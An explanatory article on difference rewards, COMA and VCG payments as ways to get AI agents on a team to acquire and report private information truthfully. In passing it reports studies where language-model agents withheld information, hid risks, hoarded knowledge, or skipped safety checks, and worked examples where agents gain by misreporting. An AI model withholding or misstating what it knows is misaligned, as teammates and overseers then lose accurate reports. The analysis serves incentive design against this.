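# Difference rewards and truthful information sharing in multi-agent AI systems

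## Why would agents on the same team fail to share what they know?

A difference reward gives each member of a team the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that member's contribution. Engineers use such rewards to train groups of learning programs, and economists have studied similar rules since the 1960s as a way to get truthful reports from people with interests of their own. Both uses are relevant to teams of AI agents, where only one agent knows much of what the team needs to know. For example, one agent has read a log file and another has run a test, and the rest of the team learns each finding only if the agent that has it shares it.

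Each agent holds a private signal, which is information that the other agents and the designer do not see. It sends a report, which may match the signal, leave some of it out or contradict it. An aggregator (a rule, a model or a person) turns the reports into one decision for the team, and afterwards someone measures how well the decision turned out. The designer sees the reports, the decision and the result, and has to compute each agent's reward from them.

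Sharing information can help a team considerably. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents share a directory while they worked on unfamiliar puzzles. A team of any given size matched the success rate of four times as many agents working alone, though working alone could be better when computing time was short or progress was hard to measure. Yet some of the language models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) withheld information even though they had instructions to maximise the group's success and sending it had no downside for them.

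### What a shared goal guarantees

The economic theory of teams begins with the case where nobody gains by hiding information. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization", and he and Roy Radner developed the theory in a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, describes a model with a list of possible states of the world, each with a probability. Each agent's signal narrows the list, and the team wants a rule that uses all the signals together to choose the actions with the highest expected payoff. The remaining problem is choosing which messages to send, since communication uses resources.

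Agents in this model have no incentive to lie because each one's payoff is the team's result. Suppose the agents follow the joint plan of reporting and deciding that gives the team its highest expected result. If one agent could raise its own payoff by departing from the plan, it would also raise the team's result, so the plan would not have been the best one. The best plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) describes a team in the same way, as a game in which every player has the identical payoff function. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) states that the standard team problem contains "no incentive problem since there is no conflict of interest".

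This guarantee is limited because the best plan need not be the only stable one. Suppose two agents each read a component's temperature from an accurate gauge, the aggregator averages their reports, and both agents want the average to be right. If the gauge shows 20 degrees and both report 20, neither can do better by changing its report. But if one agent habitually adds 4 degrees, the other does best by subtracting 4. This pair of habits is also a Nash equilibrium, even though both reports are false, because the average is still correct.

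Honesty in the gauge example can be called a truthful equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each agent provided the others are honest. It is not a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other agents do, because an agent with an exaggerating colleague does better by correcting for the exaggeration. Dominant strategies are appealing, as Maskin points out, because an agent that has one need not form beliefs about what the others know or how they will behave. The difference matters in practice to a designer who mixes agents from several makers and cannot vouch for all of them.

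Radner's definition also requires common beliefs, and without them an agent may misreport even when it shares the team's goal. For example, an agent may think most components in this batch are bad, while the aggregator it reports to starts from even odds. The agent may then overstate a mildly worrying test result so that the aggregator makes the call the agent believes is right.

Team members may also withhold information because they worry about one another's motivation. *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, by Blanes i Vidal and Möller, studies members who share a goal but must each work to carry out the team's decision. Members keep quiet about private evidence against the project the team initially prefers, so the team may pursue that project even when every member privately knows that another would be more productive. Some of this concealment makes the team better off, but members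 conceal more than would be best. Because each bears the burden of its own effort, their payoffs are not quite identical despite the common goal, and the simple argument for honesty no longer applies.

### Where goals come apart

A more ordinary problem arises when each agent is paid or trained on its own measure. Groves considers an organisation with a head and several partly independent subunits. Each subunit's manager observes local conditions and sends a message to the head, whose coordinating decision then affects the profits of every subunit. A manager who cares only about one subunit's profit can gain by influencing that decision with a false message, for instance by exaggerating what extra capital would achieve there. Groves designed compensation rules that remove this gain.

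In *Incentive-based Decentralization*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987) distinguish a "team" from a "group". Members of a team share their interests fully and so have an "automatic incentive to co-operate". Members of a group pursue their own interests, and a central authority transfers payments among them to align those interests. Pratt and Zeckhauser study when a group with such payments can do as well as a team. AI agents with separate rewards are a group in this sense, even if their designers call them a team.

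Even small misalignments between individual and common goals can lead well-informed agents to hide risks or hoard what they know, according to simulations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Agents that act for different people are an obvious case of such misalignment. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found worse group outcomes in all four of their simulated environments when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some of the agents also stalled as teams grew, so serving different users is probably only part of the explanation.

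A designer also cannot assume that more disclosure always helps. Ui notes that extra information is always favourable when individuals have a common goal but can be harmful when their goals differ. A designer can try to give agents a common goal by making every agent's reward depend on the team's result, but this works better for some parts of honesty than for others.

### What honesty requires

To tell its team the truth, an agent must acquire information, disclose it and state it accurately, and incentives can discourage any of these steps. Acquiring the information, perhaps by running a test or reading a long file, takes time or computation, or may mean giving up a reward the agent could have earned elsewhere. Groves's model already makes a similar division, splitting each strategy into observing, sending messages and deciding. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language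 Models*, measures the acquisition, communication and later use of information separately, because a team's overall success doesn't always show which of these took place.

Economists treat failures to acquire information as a problem of hidden action (moral hazard), because the designer cannot see whether the agent made the effort. They treat failures to disclose information or report it accurately as a problem of hidden information (adverse selection), because the designer does not know what signal the agent already has. A reward that solves one problem may not solve the other, so an agent with no reason to lie about a test result may also have no reason to run the test.

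An agent can also withhold information without saying anything false, by sending nothing, sending less than it knows or sending it later than it could. A false statement can at least be checked, whereas an agent that withholds looks much like one with nothing to report. A message can be useful without being accurate. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) reward language models according to how much a message helps teammates reach the right answer. They had to add a separate check on whether the sender had any evidence for the message, since an invented fact can happen to point to the right answer. From here on, truthful reporting means sending one's private signal accurately and in full.

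### A component that is safe or faulty

Suppose a team must call a component safe or faulty, and the two are equally likely before any evidence comes in. A correct call scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so a team without information expects 0.5 whichever call it makes. If the component has probability *q* of being faulty given the reports, the best call is "faulty" when *q* is above one half and "safe" when it is below, and the team's expected score is the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. Evidence therefore raises the team's expected score only if it would change the call in at least some cases.

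Suppose one agent can run a test that is right 80 percent of the time, whether the component is safe or faulty, and no other agent knows anything. A team that follows the test expects a reward of 0.8, which is 0.3 more than by guessing. If running the test uses up 0.1 of reward, the team is better off with the test. But if four agents split the team's reward equally and the tester alone loses the 0.1, the tester's share of the gain is only 0.075, so it has no reason to run the test. This is called free-riding, where an agent leaves useful work to others or undone because it would bear the whole burden and get only part of the benefit.

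Malenfant, building on Bengt Holmström's economic theory of moral hazard in teams, states that effort adding more output than it costs is worthwhile for the team but unattractive to an agent whose share of that output is less than the cost. Ui quantifies this distortion with a model of a firm in which each of *n* players receives an equal share of the firm's value and pays for its own actions. The players' equilibria are the same as those of a team that counts everybody's costs in full but only one *n*-th of the value. Jones (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in teams of language models become less likely to check for safety failures in the system as a whole, a diffusion of responsibility loosely related to free-riding.

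Partners in a firm have to split the profit because they cannot each take home all of it. Rewards in training are only numbers, so a designer can give every agent the whole team result, which is called the shared reward. Groves likewise notes that when compensation serves as a "success indicator" rather than as money, there is no reason for the sum to match any particular fraction of what the organisation earns. An agent that receives the full 0.3 for a test costing 0.1 will run it. In the firm just described, the shared reward would make the players behave like a team that counts both value and costs in full.

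In theory, then, the shared reward deals with free-riding, but it is a weak signal to learn from. An agent that learns by trial and error has little to go on except its own behaviour and the reward that followed. When the team judges the component correctly, every agent receives 1, including the agent whose test determined the answer, any agent that kept silent, and any agent whose wrong report the aggregator overruled. Working out whose action produced the result is the credit assignment problem. It tends to get harder as the team grows, because more of the variation in each agent's reward comes from what the others did.

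Groves saw the same drawback in profit-sharing, which induces the right behaviour in his model but does not distinguish employees who perform well from those who do not. The familiar alternative is to pay a wage only to employees who do the job correctly. This distinguishes them perfectly, but the head of the organisation must know what every employee should have done, which is impossible if the right action depends on information that only the employee has. Difference rewards are meant to get some of the wage's precision from the measured team result by subtracting what the team would have achieved without the agent's contribution.

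What the team would have achieved anyway depends on the other agents' information, so the example has three versions. With independent signals, each agent runs its own test and the errors are unrelated. With duplicate signals, several agents hold the same test result. In the third version, the signals are useful only together. One agent knows the pressure reading and another knows which of two models is installed. A reading that is normal for one model means failure in the other, so either fact alone leaves the chance of failure at one half, but both together determine the answer. Chen and colleagues found related cases with language models. An agent earned nothing for repeating a fact that every teammate already had, and some true facts made the right answer look less likely until other facts arrived.

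Rewarding an agent for the difference it makes has to work for all three versions of the problem. To decide whether truth is the agent's best report, we have to compare it with a false report, silence, a partial or late report, and never having run the test. The answer also depends on whether the other agents are honest, how the aggregator weighs the reports, and what the private information is about. Maskin distinguishes private values, where an agent's payoff from a decision depends only on its own information, from common values, where it also depends on the others' information. The component is a case of common values, because every test is evidence about the same fact and every agent's reward depends on that fact.

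## How do difference rewards and counterfactual baselines work?

A difference reward is the team's result minus a number that the agent's own behaviour cannot change. Let *z* stand for what all the agents do, *z₋ᵢ* for what everyone except agent *i* does, and *G*(*z*) for the team's result. Agent *i* then receives

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − b(z₋ᵢ)

where *b* is the counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how the team would have done had the agent acted otherwise. The usual choice of *b*, the team's result without the agent's contribution, makes the reward leave-one-out credit. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define the difference reward in this way.

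To compute leave-one-out credit for an agent's report about the component, the designer runs the aggregator once with all the reports and once without that agent's, then scores both decisions against the truth. The credit is the first score minus the second. An agent that runs the team's only test receives the full gain of 0.3 on average, and a teammate that sends nothing receives zero. The shared reward would give each of them 0.8.

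### Why the reward stays aligned with the team's result

Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a system "factored" when any change by a single agent raises that agent's reward if and only if it raises the team's result. Every difference reward has this property. Suppose agent *i* switches from action *a* to action *a′* while the others keep theirs. Its reward changes by

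[G(a′, z₋ᵢ) − b(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(a, z₋ᵢ) − b(z₋ᵢ)]
= G(a′, z₋ᵢ) − G(a, z₋ᵢ)

which is exactly the change in the team's result. The proof assumes nothing about *G*, and it also holds on average, so an agent that doesn't know what its teammates will report should still choose whatever gives the team the best expected result.

The shared reward is the special case where *b* is zero, so it is also factored, and the two kinds of reward have the same Nash equilibria. In the earlier example of the two gauges, the agent that adds 4 degrees and the agent that subtracts 4 would still have no reason to change under a difference reward.

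Rewarding each agent for its own part of the result does not guarantee alignment, even when the parts add up to *G*. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes every journey worse. Six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each trip has a cost of 83. Then a shortcut opens between the routes. If every driver minimises the cost of its own trip, two drivers end up on each of the three paths, and the cost of every trip rises to 92. A difference reward would also count the delay a driver causes the others, which brings the total for a driver on the shortcut to 153. Moving to one of the old routes would raise the cost of the driver's own trip to 93 but lower that total to 125, so the driver would move. In simulated data networks, Wolpert and Tumer found that shortest-path routing, in which each router minimises the cost of its own traffic, had a per-packet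 cost up to 32 percent higher than routing trained on difference rewards.

The proof fails if the agent can influence the baseline, which can easily happen when agents send messages. Suppose an agent reports a fault and the aggregator therefore labels the component faulty. If the designer deletes the report but keeps the label, the result stays the same, and the agent gets zero reward whatever it reports. The designer has to run the aggregator again without the report. If a teammate read the report before writing its own, the designer must also replace or remove the teammate's report, since the first agent influenced it.

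Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to fix everything the agent's action affects, which they call its effect set, at a preset value. The designer then doesn't need to simulate what would have happened instead, but does need to know what the action affected, which Wolpert and Tumer could only approximate in their experiments. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that act in a fixed order, including teams of language models. Its baseline depends only on what earlier agents did, and it averages over the agent's possible actions and the later agents' responses to each.

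### Three agents with independent tests

Suppose three agents each test the component. Each test is right 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. All three agents report their results truthfully, and the majority decides. The team is correct if all three tests are right (probability 0.512) or exactly two are (probability 0.384), so its accuracy is 0.896.

Without one of the agents, two reports remain. Both are right with probability 0.64, and they disagree with probability 0.32. If a coin toss settles disagreements, accuracy is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, so each agent's expected difference reward is 0.096. The agent's reward is nonzero only when the other two disagree, as this table shows (a coin toss counts as half a point).

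| Other two reports | Probability | Result without the agent | Result if the agent is right | Result if the agent is wrong | Agent's reward if right | Agent's reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.32 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three expected rewards add up to 0.288, but the team gained 0.396 over guessing. The first report raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, the second adds nothing because a disagreement leads to a coin toss, and the third adds 0.096. Leave-one-out credit treats every agent as the third to arrive, so no agent receives credit for the 0.3 gained from the first report. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which agents could join, would distribute the full 0.396 among them.

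The shortfall need not matter in training. An agent deciding whether to run a test should compare the test's cost with what the team would lose without the test, and the difference reward measures that loss. If each test costs 0.1 and a third test adds only 0.096, an agent trained on this reward would rightly skip the third test.

However, this comparison considers one agent at a time, so it can miss improvements that need several agents to change together. Suppose each test deducts 0.06 from the team's score. With three tests, the team scores 0.896 − 0.18 = 0.716. No agent gains by stopping alone, because that avoids a deduction of 0.06 but lowers the score before deductions by 0.096. Yet if two agents stopped together, the team would score 0.74 with the one remaining test.

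### Noise in large teams

The shared reward is already aligned with the team's result, so subtracting a baseline is meant to make learning easier. Deshmukh and colleagues define a reward's opacity as its variance over the teammates' actions with the agent's own action fixed. *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* (Wolpert and Lawson, 2001) defines it as the ratio of how much the reward changes when the other agents change their actions to how much it changes when the agent changes its own. Under either definition, high opacity makes credit assignment harder.

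The simplest case is a team whose result is the sum of separate contributions, each varying independently with variance 1. Under the shared reward, one teammate adds noise of variance 1 to an agent's reward, and 99 teammates add noise of variance 99. The agent's own action has the same effect in both teams, so in the larger team it needs about 99 times as many trials to measure that effect equally well. Leave-one-out credit removes all of this noise, because the other 99 contributions appear in both the team's result and the result without the agent, and they cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

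The subtraction cancels only part of the variance from teammates when agents' contributions interact, as in a majority vote. In the example with three tests, being right instead of wrong raises an agent's expected reward by 0.32 under both the shared reward and the difference reward, as it must if both are factored. Averaged over how often the agent is right or wrong, teammates add a variance of about 0.077 under the shared reward and 0.054 under the difference reward, so the subtraction makes learning somewhat easier with only three agents.

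Devlin and colleagues tested a larger team in which 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each most enjoyable with seven visitors. In the one-step version, agents rewarded based on the enjoyment of their own section did poorly. Agents rewarded based on the whole beach's enjoyment did significantly better, and agents given difference rewards did significantly better still.

### Choosing what to subtract

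Any baseline that the agent cannot influence keeps the reward aligned, but some baselines leave much more noise than others. Wolpert and Tumer's Wonderful Life Utility replaces the agent's action with a fixed one, called the clamping parameter:

WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here *cᵢ* is the fixed action, often set to zero, which roughly means that the agent was never there. The name "wonderful life utility" comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees the world as it would have been without him.

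In the component example, the designer could replace an agent's report with a fixed report of "safe" instead of deleting it. An agent that reports "safe" then always receives zero, whether it is right or wrong. An agent that reports "faulty" receives +1 or −1 when the other two agents disagree, and zero otherwise. This changes when an agent receives a nonzero reward, but the expected reward is still 0.096 and the same report is still better in each situation.

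A baseline that deletes the agent is not always the best choice. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated 100 people choosing formats for their home music systems. A baseline that assumed the person chose no format performed far worse than one that assumed the person chose every format. The researchers describe the first baseline as essentially the Groves mechanism from economics, a relative of the VCG payment.

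Within this family of rewards, the one with the lowest opacity, under some approximations, is the Aristocrat Utility. Its baseline is the average result over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one:

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σ πᵢ(a′) · G(z₋ᵢ, a′)

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions *a′* and *πᵢ*(*a′*) is the probability of each. An agent therefore earns a positive reward for doing better than its own average.

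Wolpert and Lawson describe a self-consistency problem that the weights cause. The designer computes the baseline from the agent's current probabilities, but the agent changes its behaviour as it learns from the resulting reward, so those probabilities go out of date. Updating them changes the reward again. A fixed clamping parameter avoids this loop but is somewhat noisier.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, compared several baselines on the bar problem, in which 60 agents choose which nights each week to visit a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. A night with *y* visitors adds *y*·e^(−*y*/*c*) to the team's result, an amount that is highest when *y* equals *c*. If each agent goes out once a week, *c* is 3, and the best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh. Agents that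 only looked for quiet nights would never settle on this, because the 42 would all switch to quieter ones.

The experiment compared the shared reward with three clamping choices, which assumed that the agent had attended no nights, every night, or an equal fraction of every night. The fractional choice approximates the Aristocrat Utility for an agent that picks nights at random. Wolpert and Tumer varied the number of nights each agent had to attend from one to six and averaged 20 runs:

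- With the fractional baseline, agents did well in every version, and the result depended little on how much they explored.
- With the no-nights baseline, performance fell slightly as the number of nights increased, and agents needed a more careful setting for exploration.
- With the every-night baseline, agents did poorly when they attended few nights, but matched the fractional baseline at six nights, where the two assumptions are nearly the same.
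- With the shared reward, agents did poorly in every version.

All four rewards are factored, so the gaps in their results reflect how easily the agents could learn. The every-night baseline did poorly because it makes an agent's reward depend on how crowded the bar was on nights the agent didn't attend. If an agent attends only Monday, assuming it attended every night changes the calculated result for the other six nights. The no-nights baseline changes only Monday's result, so the agent needs to know only Monday's attendance to compute its reward. Wolpert and Tumer (2001) report in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that the Aristocrat Utility and a new variant of the Wonderful Life Utility can significantly outperform the difference rewards they had tested before.

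A reward with little noise can train a better team even if it is somewhat misaligned with the team's goal. In simulations with 50 agents, Wolpert and Lawson found that low-opacity rewards that were not factored consistently outperformed their factored counterparts. A designer who picks the reward that trains the best team may therefore pick one that sometimes lets an agent gain at the team's expense.

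### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Difference rewards usually require a simulator, or a formula for *G*, to work out what would have happened otherwise. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA that learns the counterfactual with a neural network instead. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action based on what the agent has observed. A separate network, the critic, sees the full state *s* and everyone's actions *a*, and learns to predict the team's future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*). The critic is needed only during training. An agent's credit, called its advantage, is

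Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

where *hᵢ* is what the agent has observed and the sum runs over its possible actions *a′ᵢ*. This is the Aristocrat Utility with the critic's predictions in place of *G*. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes COMA as a way of computing difference rewards from a learned critic rather than a model of the environment.

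COMA is a policy-gradient method, which means that training adjusts each policy in small steps, making an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The baseline has no effect on the average direction of these steps. Each step is proportional to the advantage times the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. Averaged over the agent's actions, the baseline contributes

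b · Σ πᵢ ∇log πᵢ = b · Σ ∇πᵢ = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The calculation needs *b* to be the same whichever action the agent takes, the same condition that makes a difference reward factored. It also explains why COMA avoids the self-consistency problem. The baseline still changes as the policy changes, but its average contribution to the learning step stays at zero.

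The baseline changes the variance of the steps. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) proves that the extra variance caused by teammates' exploration can grow linearly with the number of agents, and that COMA's baseline essentially removes this dependence on team size. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its surroundings. COMA's average win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher, depending on the battle, than that of a version with an ordinary baseline, which predicts the team's reward from the state alone and so does not single out the agent's action.

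These guarantees depend on an accurate critic. Moghaddasi built a simulator for *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) in which eight agents fight a spreading fire and any moment can be replayed with different actions under the same random events. The burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 20.9 percent with difference rewards computed by replay and 26.6 percent with the shared reward. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs. Credit from a COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward.

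The critics predicted the team's total reward well, explaining about 90 percent of its variation, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. At each moment an agent chose one of 20 actions, and the critic learned only from the outcome of that action. Its estimates for the other 19 could therefore be wrong even when its predictions for the chosen actions were accurate, and a counterfactual baseline is calculated from those estimates. Accurate predictions of the team's reward are therefore weak evidence that a critic assigns credit correctly.

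### Private information

The researchers who developed difference rewards deliberately set aside the question of honesty. Wolpert and Lawson describe mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to get truthful reports, as largely tailored to humans, who have hidden variables they "do not want to reveal". Wolpert and Tumer (1999) argue in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that a designer of artificial agents controls their entire "psychology", which "obviates the need for honesty-elicitation" mechanisms such as auctions.

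This argument is convincing for preferences. An auctioneer has to find out what a bidder wants, while a designer who writes an agent's reward already knows what the agent wants. But the agent can still have private evidence. For example, the designer may not know the result when the agent tests the component.

In the bar problem and the wildfire simulation, an agent's action affects the result directly. A visitor adds to the crowd regardless of the attendance it expected, and water wets the ground regardless of what the agent knew about the fire. By contrast, a report affects the component decision only through the aggregator. Factoredness ensures that the report that is best for the team's measured result is also best for the agent, but whether that report is true depends on how the aggregator uses reports.

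## When does marginal pay make truth the best report?

Economists answered this question in the 1970s for the case where each agent's private signal is how much it would gain from each decision the team might take. If the aggregator picks the decision with the highest total reported gain, and each agent ends up with its marginal contribution to that total, no agent can do better than to report its gains truthfully. The result grew out of Groves's work on how to pay the managers of a firm.

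### Groves's firm

Groves looked for pay rules that would lead a firm's managers to send accurate messages to the firm's head and make good local decisions, without requiring the head to know anything beyond those messages.

Groves compares three schemes, including the wage for correct work and profit-sharing. The wage protects managers from their colleagues' mistakes but asks the head to know too much. Profit-sharing asks little of the head, but every manager's pay falls when one of them performs badly. Under the third scheme, which Groves calls "own profit", manager *i* keeps the subunit's profit *vᵢ* and also receives a payment from the head:

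payᵢ = vᵢ + E[profit of the rest of the firm | messages] − Aᵢ

The middle term is the head's estimate of what everyone else will earn, and *Aᵢ* is a fixed charge that Groves likens to the price of a franchise. A manager who exaggerates to get more capital raises the subunit's own profit. But the other subunits get less capital, which lowers the head's estimate of their profit and the manager's pay with it, so the manager gains only if the firm as a whole gains.

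Groves proves that this scheme leads to the best messages and decisions for the firm under three main conditions:

- Local conditions in different subunits are statistically independent. If demand in two regions rose and fell together, a manager could report strong demand in one region, and the head would then expect higher profits in the other region too. The false report would raise the manager's pay without improving any decision.
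- Subunits affect one another only through the head's decision. The head can then work out from the messages how one manager's report changes the others' profits.
- Each subunit's profit goes to that subunit. The manager already feels this part of the result, so the head has to supply only the rest.

Groves also considers a firm whose head receives all the profits and can therefore observe them. Profit-sharing and the own-profit scheme both work in such a firm. The own-profit scheme requires more of the head, but it protects each manager's pay from colleagues' poor local decisions. Colleagues' false messages can still affect that pay, because the head relies on those messages to make decisions.

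The payment can also take the form of a price. In Groves's worked example, a resource manager announces a price, each enterprise replies with the amount it would want at that price, and the manager divides up the supply and charges for it. The charge per unit usually differs between enterprises. If all the enterprises are alike, they face the same rule, which is a quantity discount.

This theorem shows only that truthful reporting is an equilibrium. The head estimates the other subunits' profits by assuming that their managers have told the truth, so the argument that one manager should be honest depends on the others being honest too.

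### The payment and the proof

The stronger guarantee came from changing what the agents report. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits Groves and Martin Loeb with showing that telling the truth is a dominant strategy when agents can report their full preferences. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, had already proved this for preferences that can be described by a single number.

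Let *vᵢ*(*d*) be agent *i*'s true value for decision *d*, and let *v̂ᵢ* be the values it reports. The aggregator picks the decision *d\** with the highest total reported value. Agent *i* then receives the payment

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(d*) − hᵢ(v̂₋ᵢ)

The sum is what the other agents say the decision is worth to them. The second term, *hᵢ*, can be any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. A negative payment is a charge. Agent *i*'s total payoff is its own value plus the payment:

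vᵢ(d*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(d*) − hᵢ(v̂₋ᵢ)

The agent cannot change *hᵢ*, so it wants the decision that maximises the sum of the first two terms. If it reports *v̂ᵢ* = *vᵢ*, the aggregator chooses that decision. No other report can produce a better decision for the agent, whether or not the others tell the truth, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

The proof assumes that payments add to an agent's payoff, so one unit of payment is worth the same to the agent whatever the decision. It also assumes private values, as Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) states at the start. The proof therefore does not cover evidence about a shared fact, such as whether a component is faulty.

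Clarke's choice for *hᵢ* is the highest total value the other agents could reach without agent *i*:

hᵢ = max over d of Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(d)

With this baseline, an honest agent's total payoff is its marginal contribution, which is the best total with the agent minus the best total without it. The payment is the agent's effect on everyone else, and it is usually a charge because the agent takes up something the others could have used. The name Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, usually refers to this version. William Vickrey's single-item auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, is a special case. If no decision has a negative value for anyone, an honest agent is never worse off for taking part, which matters when agents have owners who could take them elsewhere.

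### Three agents and two jobs

Suppose three companies each send an agent to a platform offering two jobs, debugging and translation. Each agent can take one job, and only its company knows how much it would profit from each.

| Agent | Profit from debugging | Profit from translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

The best assignment gives translation to A and debugging to B, for a total profit of 13. The second-best gives debugging to A and translation to C, for a total of 12.

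Without A, the other two could earn 10, with B debugging and C translating. In the chosen assignment they earn 7, so A pays 3 and keeps 6 − 3 = 3. Without B, the others could earn 12. They now earn 6, so B pays 6 and keeps 7 − 6 = 1. C earns nothing and doesn't change what the others can earn, so it pays nothing and keeps nothing. Each agent keeps its marginal contribution, which is 13 − 10 = 3 for A, 13 − 12 = 1 for B and 13 − 13 = 0 for C.

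Agent A would rather have the debugging job, which is worth 9 to it instead of 6. If it reports a debugging profit of 12, it gets that job and C gets translation. But the others then earn 3 instead of the 10 they could have earned without A, so A pays the difference of 7. It keeps 9 − 7 = 2, which is 1 less than it would have kept by reporting honestly. Total profit also falls from 13 to 12.

Agent A might instead understate its translation profit, hoping for a lower charge. If it reports 5.5, the assignment and the charge of 3 stay the same, because A's report affects its charge only by changing who gets which job. If A reports less than 5, the platform gives it the debugging job, and A keeps 2.

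### The payment beside the difference reward

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the VCG payment and the difference reward as one formula, used both to make agents truthful and to make learning less noisy. The difference reward matches the agent's total payoff rather than the payment alone, since A's payment is −3 while its marginal contribution is +3. In both cases the designer subtracts from the total a term that the agent can't influence, so the agent gains from changing its behavior exactly when the total rises.

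Whether the two formulas agree in practice depends on what the designer holds fixed when removing an agent. Clarke's baseline allows the others to be reassigned, whereas Garrido-Merchán's difference reward keeps their actions as they were. If the actions are the reports, the designer keeps B's and C's reports, reruns the assignment without A and gets a baseline of 10, as Clarke does. If the designer instead keeps the assignment and only deletes A from it, B still debugs, nobody translates, and the baseline is 7. An honest A then gets 13 − 7 = 6. If A exaggerates its debugging profit, the total is 12 and the baseline is C's 3, so A gets 9, more than it gets by being honest. A can now influence its own baseline because its report decides which jobs the others have.

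The two rules also use different information. A designer who pays difference rewards measures the team's result. The platform does not observe what a job is worth to A, and doesn't need to, because A collects that profit itself. The platform relies on the other agents' reports for their profits.

This makes honesty more robust under VCG. Suppose B mistakenly reports a debugging profit of 5 instead of 7. If A is honest, the platform gives debugging to A and translation to C, for a true total of 12. A could offset the error by falsely reporting a translation profit of 8, which would restore the assignment worth 13. If A's reward is the measured total minus the total without A, this lie raises its reward from 2 to 3. Under VCG, A's payoff uses B's reported 5, so the same lie lowers it from 4 to 3.

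A difference reward based on measured results can therefore make truthful reporting a best reply when teammates are honest, while VCG makes it a best reply whether or not they are. In this case, though, truthful reporting, the dominant strategy under VCG, gives the team 12, while a well-informed lie would have given it 13.

Both rules also depend on an aggregator that uses honest reports well. Suppose the platform uses a greedy method, a common shortcut that repeatedly makes the most profitable match still available instead of doing a full search. With honest reports, it gives debugging to A and then translation to C, for a total of 12, and A keeps 2 after a charge of 7. If A reports a debugging profit of only 5, the greedy method gives debugging to B and translation to A. The total rises to 13 and A keeps 3. The payment still aligns A's interests with the total, but the greedy method reaches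 the higher total only when A misreports.

*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) reports the same effect in simulated markets for AI services. One agent at a time misstated its values while the rest stayed truthful. When a greedy method missed the best allocation, the agent could gain by misreporting. At full capacity with 90 agents, the average gain in utility was 0.151, and the report that gained the agent the most was false in all ten runs. When the greedy method happened to find the best allocation, misreporting gained essentially nothing.

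Exact optimisation can be slow because the number of possible assignments grows very quickly with the number of jobs and agents. A designer of language-model teams may also have only noisy estimates of each agent's contribution. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a comparable guarantee can hold under those conditions.

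### Why other payments fail, and where the money goes

Laffont and Green (1977) showed in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that, if agents may have any preferences, every rule that always picks an efficient decision and makes truth a dominant strategy is a Groves rule. A designer who wants the same guarantee with fewer drawbacks can therefore change only the baseline *hᵢ*.

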